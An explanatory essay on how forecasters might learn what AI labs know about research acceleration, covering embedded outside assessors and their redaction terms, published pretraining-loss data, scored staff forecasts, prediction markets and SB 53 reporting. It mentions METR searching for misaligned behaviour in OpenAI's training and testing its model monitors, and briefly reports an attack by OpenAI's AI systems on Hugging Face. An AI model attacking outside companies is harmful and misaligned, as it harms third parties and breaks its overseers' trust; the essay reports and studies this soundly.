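Eleven days after METR's report on Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it would also let in outside assessors. But none of its agreements covers how much AI is speeding up its research, so forecasters still have only one assessment of that kind. Forecasters might also learn what labs know from published data, staff forecasts, market prices or legally required reports, though people can game all of these.

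### Outside assessors

An assessor gets access to a lab's models, records and staff, then gives outsiders its conclusions and as much of the evidence as the lab allows. The assessor's contract with the lab therefore matters almost as much as the assessor's skill.

Contracts between AI labs and outside reviewers have changed quickly. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and each approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic did neither, but a reader who sees only published reviews can't tell whether Anthropic would have let a harsher one appear.

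*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the arrangement Anthropic announced in October gives it no veto. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the METR team has company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted. In the acceleration assessment, which began two months before the announcement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

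OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. Two of them have published detailed terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further conditions.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
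|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks; OpenAI must approve its members |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
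| May the assessor say that redactions affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The other two are METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and has a preliminary agreement to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

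The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most to forecasters. Transluce's staff will use at least one such model, but the public will read only about released ones. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This arrangement may improve oversight of OpenAI, but it gives outside forecasters little private information about capabilities.

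A lab can also influence an assessment by limiting whom the assessors meet. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who say the agreements fall well short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

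A lab can also influence an assessment through the choice of questions. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny. METR disclosed this, and also that one of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

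Redactions provide some evidence about what was removed. Suppose a lab's estimate of its acceleration is equally likely to be above or below 2, and the lab would rather hide it if it is above 2. Half the time, the number would help rivals, so the lab removes it whatever it is. Otherwise, the lab removes it only if it is above 2. The lab then removes all the high numbers and half the low ones, so a reader who finds the number missing should raise their probability that it is above 2 from 50% to 67%. If the lab redacts only to protect secrets, as intended under Apollo's terms, the probability stays at 50%. An assessor who can say which conclusions depend on the missing evidence is more useful to readers than either inference.

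The timing of publication also matters. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This is sensible for a security flaw, but if a lab's lead on capabilities is only a month or two, a delay of several weeks could remove most of the news's value to a forecaster.

### Publishing the data

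In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can form their own views. Outsiders must still trust an assessor not to lie, but they don't have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. They can also see which assessors do careful work, which makes it harder for a lab to choose a friendly one. Cotra's example is METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. She writes that a careful reader's interpretation of that report is "about as good as mine".

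OpenAI partly did this on 22 November, when it published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Mowshowitz called the release "an excellent sign". Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which in this case was OpenAI's own code. The model gives a probability to each token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln(probability), so lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of about 2, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

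Small changes in loss can be important. If the loss falls by 0.01, the probability the model gives to a typical 1,000-token passage rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

METR used OpenAI's figures to calculate, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes more computing power than the last. Something probably changed, such as the quality of the algorithms or data, or how fast OpenAI increased its computing power.

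Anyone who doubts the figure of seven can use the published data to test it by starting the fast period at a different date, leaving out one model or fitting a different curve. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic could do little to check its estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, because Anthropic had removed the reasons for it. Published data also lets readers separate a lab's results from its predictions. OpenAI's post suggested that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. A forecaster can accept the loss figures and still think that unlikely.

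We can learn less from the data about why the loss fell or what the fall means for useful work. A sevenfold change in how fast the loss fell isn't a sevenfold change in the pace of AI progress. The fast period is also less than a year long, and a few unusually good models could account for much of it.

A lab could make such data misleading without inventing a number, because it chooses the test text, which models to include and when to publish. Outsiders don't have OpenAI's private code, so they can't repeat the measurement. If a test includes recent code that AI wrote, models might find that code easier to predict, and the loss would fall even if the models hadn't improved. Near-copies of the test code in the training data would have the same effect. A lab could reduce these doubts by fixing the test text in advance, publishing on a regular schedule whatever the results, and letting an outside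 assessor run the test.

### Scored forecasts by staff

Labs could also ask their staff for probabilities on questions with set resolution dates, seal the answers, and score them once the outcomes are known. Outsiders would learn how accurate lab staff are without the staff having to reveal any evidence. No published tournament seems to have measured that accuracy.

Because the Brier score is proper, honesty is the best policy for staff who care only about their scores. To see why, suppose an employee believes that an event has probability p but reports r. The score is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't, so the employee expects

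p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The employee can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero if r = p and positive otherwise, so the honest report gives the lowest expected score. Someone who believes 70% adds 0.01 to their expected score by reporting 60% or 80%, and 0.09 by reporting 100%.

The penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny. Suppose the prize is $1,000 times (1 − the Brier score). Reporting 90% when they believe 70% costs an employee an expected $40. If the employee owns $2 million of shares and publishing the higher number would raise the share price by 0.01%, the shares gain $200, so the employee expects to come out $160 ahead by exaggerating.

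More generally, let M be the size of the prize and k the employee's gain if the published forecast went from 0% to 100%. If the gain is proportional to the change in the forecast, the most profitable exaggeration is k/(2M). In the example, k is $1,000, so the employee would like to add 50 points and therefore reports 100%. Limiting the exaggeration to 5 points would take a prize of $10,000 per question. No prize eliminates exaggeration, because a small enough one always gains the employee more than it costs in expected prize money.

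Sealing the forecasts until the outcome is known solves this, since a forecast nobody has read can't move the share price. But then outsiders can't use the forecasts when they need them. A compromise is to publish only the average of many anonymous forecasts straight away and score the individuals later. With 100 participants, each person moves the average by only a hundredth as much, so the most profitable exaggeration in the example falls from 50 points to half a point. This works only if staff don't coordinate and managers don't tell them what to say.

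The organisers also need to stop people from changing or hiding their answers. Each participant can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the forecast, and reveal the forecast later so that anyone can check it against the code. The forecast needs a long random string attached, because otherwise an outsider could compute the codes for every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. Someone could still submit hashes of ten forecasts and reveal only the best, so the organisers must limit each person to one forecast and count any that are never revealed as failures.

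A useful record would take time to build. If staff assign a 70% chance to each of a set of events and 60% of them happen, the gap would equal two standard errors only after about 96 independent questions. AI questions often depend on the same trend, so the real number would be higher. Staff may also skip questions whose answers they already know, or influence the outcomes, for instance by delaying a release.

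### Prediction markets

Insiders can profit from what they know in a prediction market without having to prove they are insiders. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 10 cents suggests a probability of about 10%. An insider who thinks the probability is 70% expects to make 60 cents on each contract bought at that price, and has a reason to keep buying until the price reaches 70 cents.

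Some markets use an automatic trader that follows a formula by the economist Robin Hanson. To move the price from p to q, someone must buy

b × [log-odds of q − log-odds of p]

contracts, at a total cost of b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), where b sets how deep the market is. If b is $1,000, moving the price from 10% to 70% takes 3,045 contracts and costs $1,099. If the insider is right about the 70%, the expected profit is about $1,030. The mean of 20 forecasts leaves the same insider at 13%, but here one well-informed person can move the price the whole way.

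Someone who knows nothing can also move a prediction market's price. If the true probability is 10%, pushing the market to 70% costs an expected $794, which is small compared with many employees' shareholdings. Other traders can profit by betting against the manipulator, and will if they are confident that the price is wrong. But a sudden jump in a market on AI may look like inside knowledge, so cautious traders might not bet against it.

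Suspicious trades on AI companies are well documented. WIRED reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. The data service Unusual Whales had flagged 77 positions from 60 accounts as possible insider trades on OpenAI events, including product release dates. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet about $309,000 on the correct outcome. Forbes reported in December 2025 that a Polymarket account had won about $1 million betting on Google's list of the year's most popular searches, after earlier profiting from the release date of a Gemini model. Winning bets don't prove that a trader has inside information, but skill doesn't easily explain why new accounts would bet heavily and correctly just before an announcement.

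Several sets of rules now forbid such trades. OpenAI told WIRED that its policies bar staff from using confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, bans trading on material non-public information. In February 2026 it announced that it had fined a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast about $20,000 and suspended the editor for two years for trading in markets about MrBeast's videos. Polymarket tightened its rules in March. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator, prohibits trading on confidential information in breach of a duty, and its enforcement staff said in February 2026 that this rule covers prediction markets.

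Hanson has long argued for letting insiders trade, because their trades make prices more accurate and everyone can read the prices for free. If a new capability has a 70% chance of arriving, a government deciding whether to prepare for it would rather see a market price of 70% than 10%. On this view, a ban on insider trading protects the other traders but gives everyone else who uses the price a less accurate one.

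Accuracy also depends on the other traders, because insiders profit only if someone takes the other side. Suppose a contract is equally likely to pay $1 or nothing, and 10% of traders already know which. The rest buy or sell at random. If the contract will pay, 55% of traders buy, and if it won't, 45% do. A dealer who wants to break even must therefore sell at 55 cents and buy at 45. If insiders are 30% of traders, the prices become 65 and 35 cents, and an ordinary trader loses an average of 15 cents per trade. Many would leave, and insiders would then have nobody to trade with.

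Trading also breaches the employee's duty to the lab, and could give someone a reason to delay a launch or leak a rival's plans. The public may gain little from it. Bets made 40 hours before a launch give outside forecasters only 40 hours' notice, and reveal more about a company's schedule than about what AI can do. A market on capabilities in 2031 would be more useful, but an insider would have to tie up money for five years to profit from it. A lab could instead run an internal market, as Google did, and publish its prices. This wouldn't breach any duty of secrecy, but the lab could shut the market down if it disliked the result.

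### Legal routes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some reporting by AI labs mandatory. Redwood Research notes that companies must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months on risks from models they use internally. The law also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days.

These reports give outside forecasters little direct help. The quarterly ones summarise the company's own assessments of catastrophic risk, not benchmark scores or measurements of research speed, and the law exempts them from public records requests. A company can also decide how thoroughly to assess a risk. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. This makes an outright lie riskier in a report than in an interview, but an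 optimistic judgement is probably allowed.

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they have good reason to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These rules do little to help an employee who expects AI to automate research next year and wants to tell a forecaster or a reporter. The information may reach an official who can act on it, but the public will probably still see only rumours or a resignation.

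Mowshowitz urges Congress to obtain the full METR report and whatever else Anthropic knows, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company. Members who read the unredacted report could judge whether the evidence supports METR's 80% figure. They could also ask experts with no ties to METR or Anthropic to examine it in private, then publish only the experts' probabilities. That would give forecasters a second opinion on the same evidence without revealing trade secrets.

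A subpoena for METR's report alone would mainly affect the lab that had given METR access. Other labs might conclude it is safer to put less in writing or not to invite assessors. Congress could reduce this problem by demanding the same measurements from every leading lab, including those that no assessor has visited. Anthropic's lawyers could still argue over what a subpoena covers, and by the time they finished, a report about October 2026 might be too old to help with a forecast.
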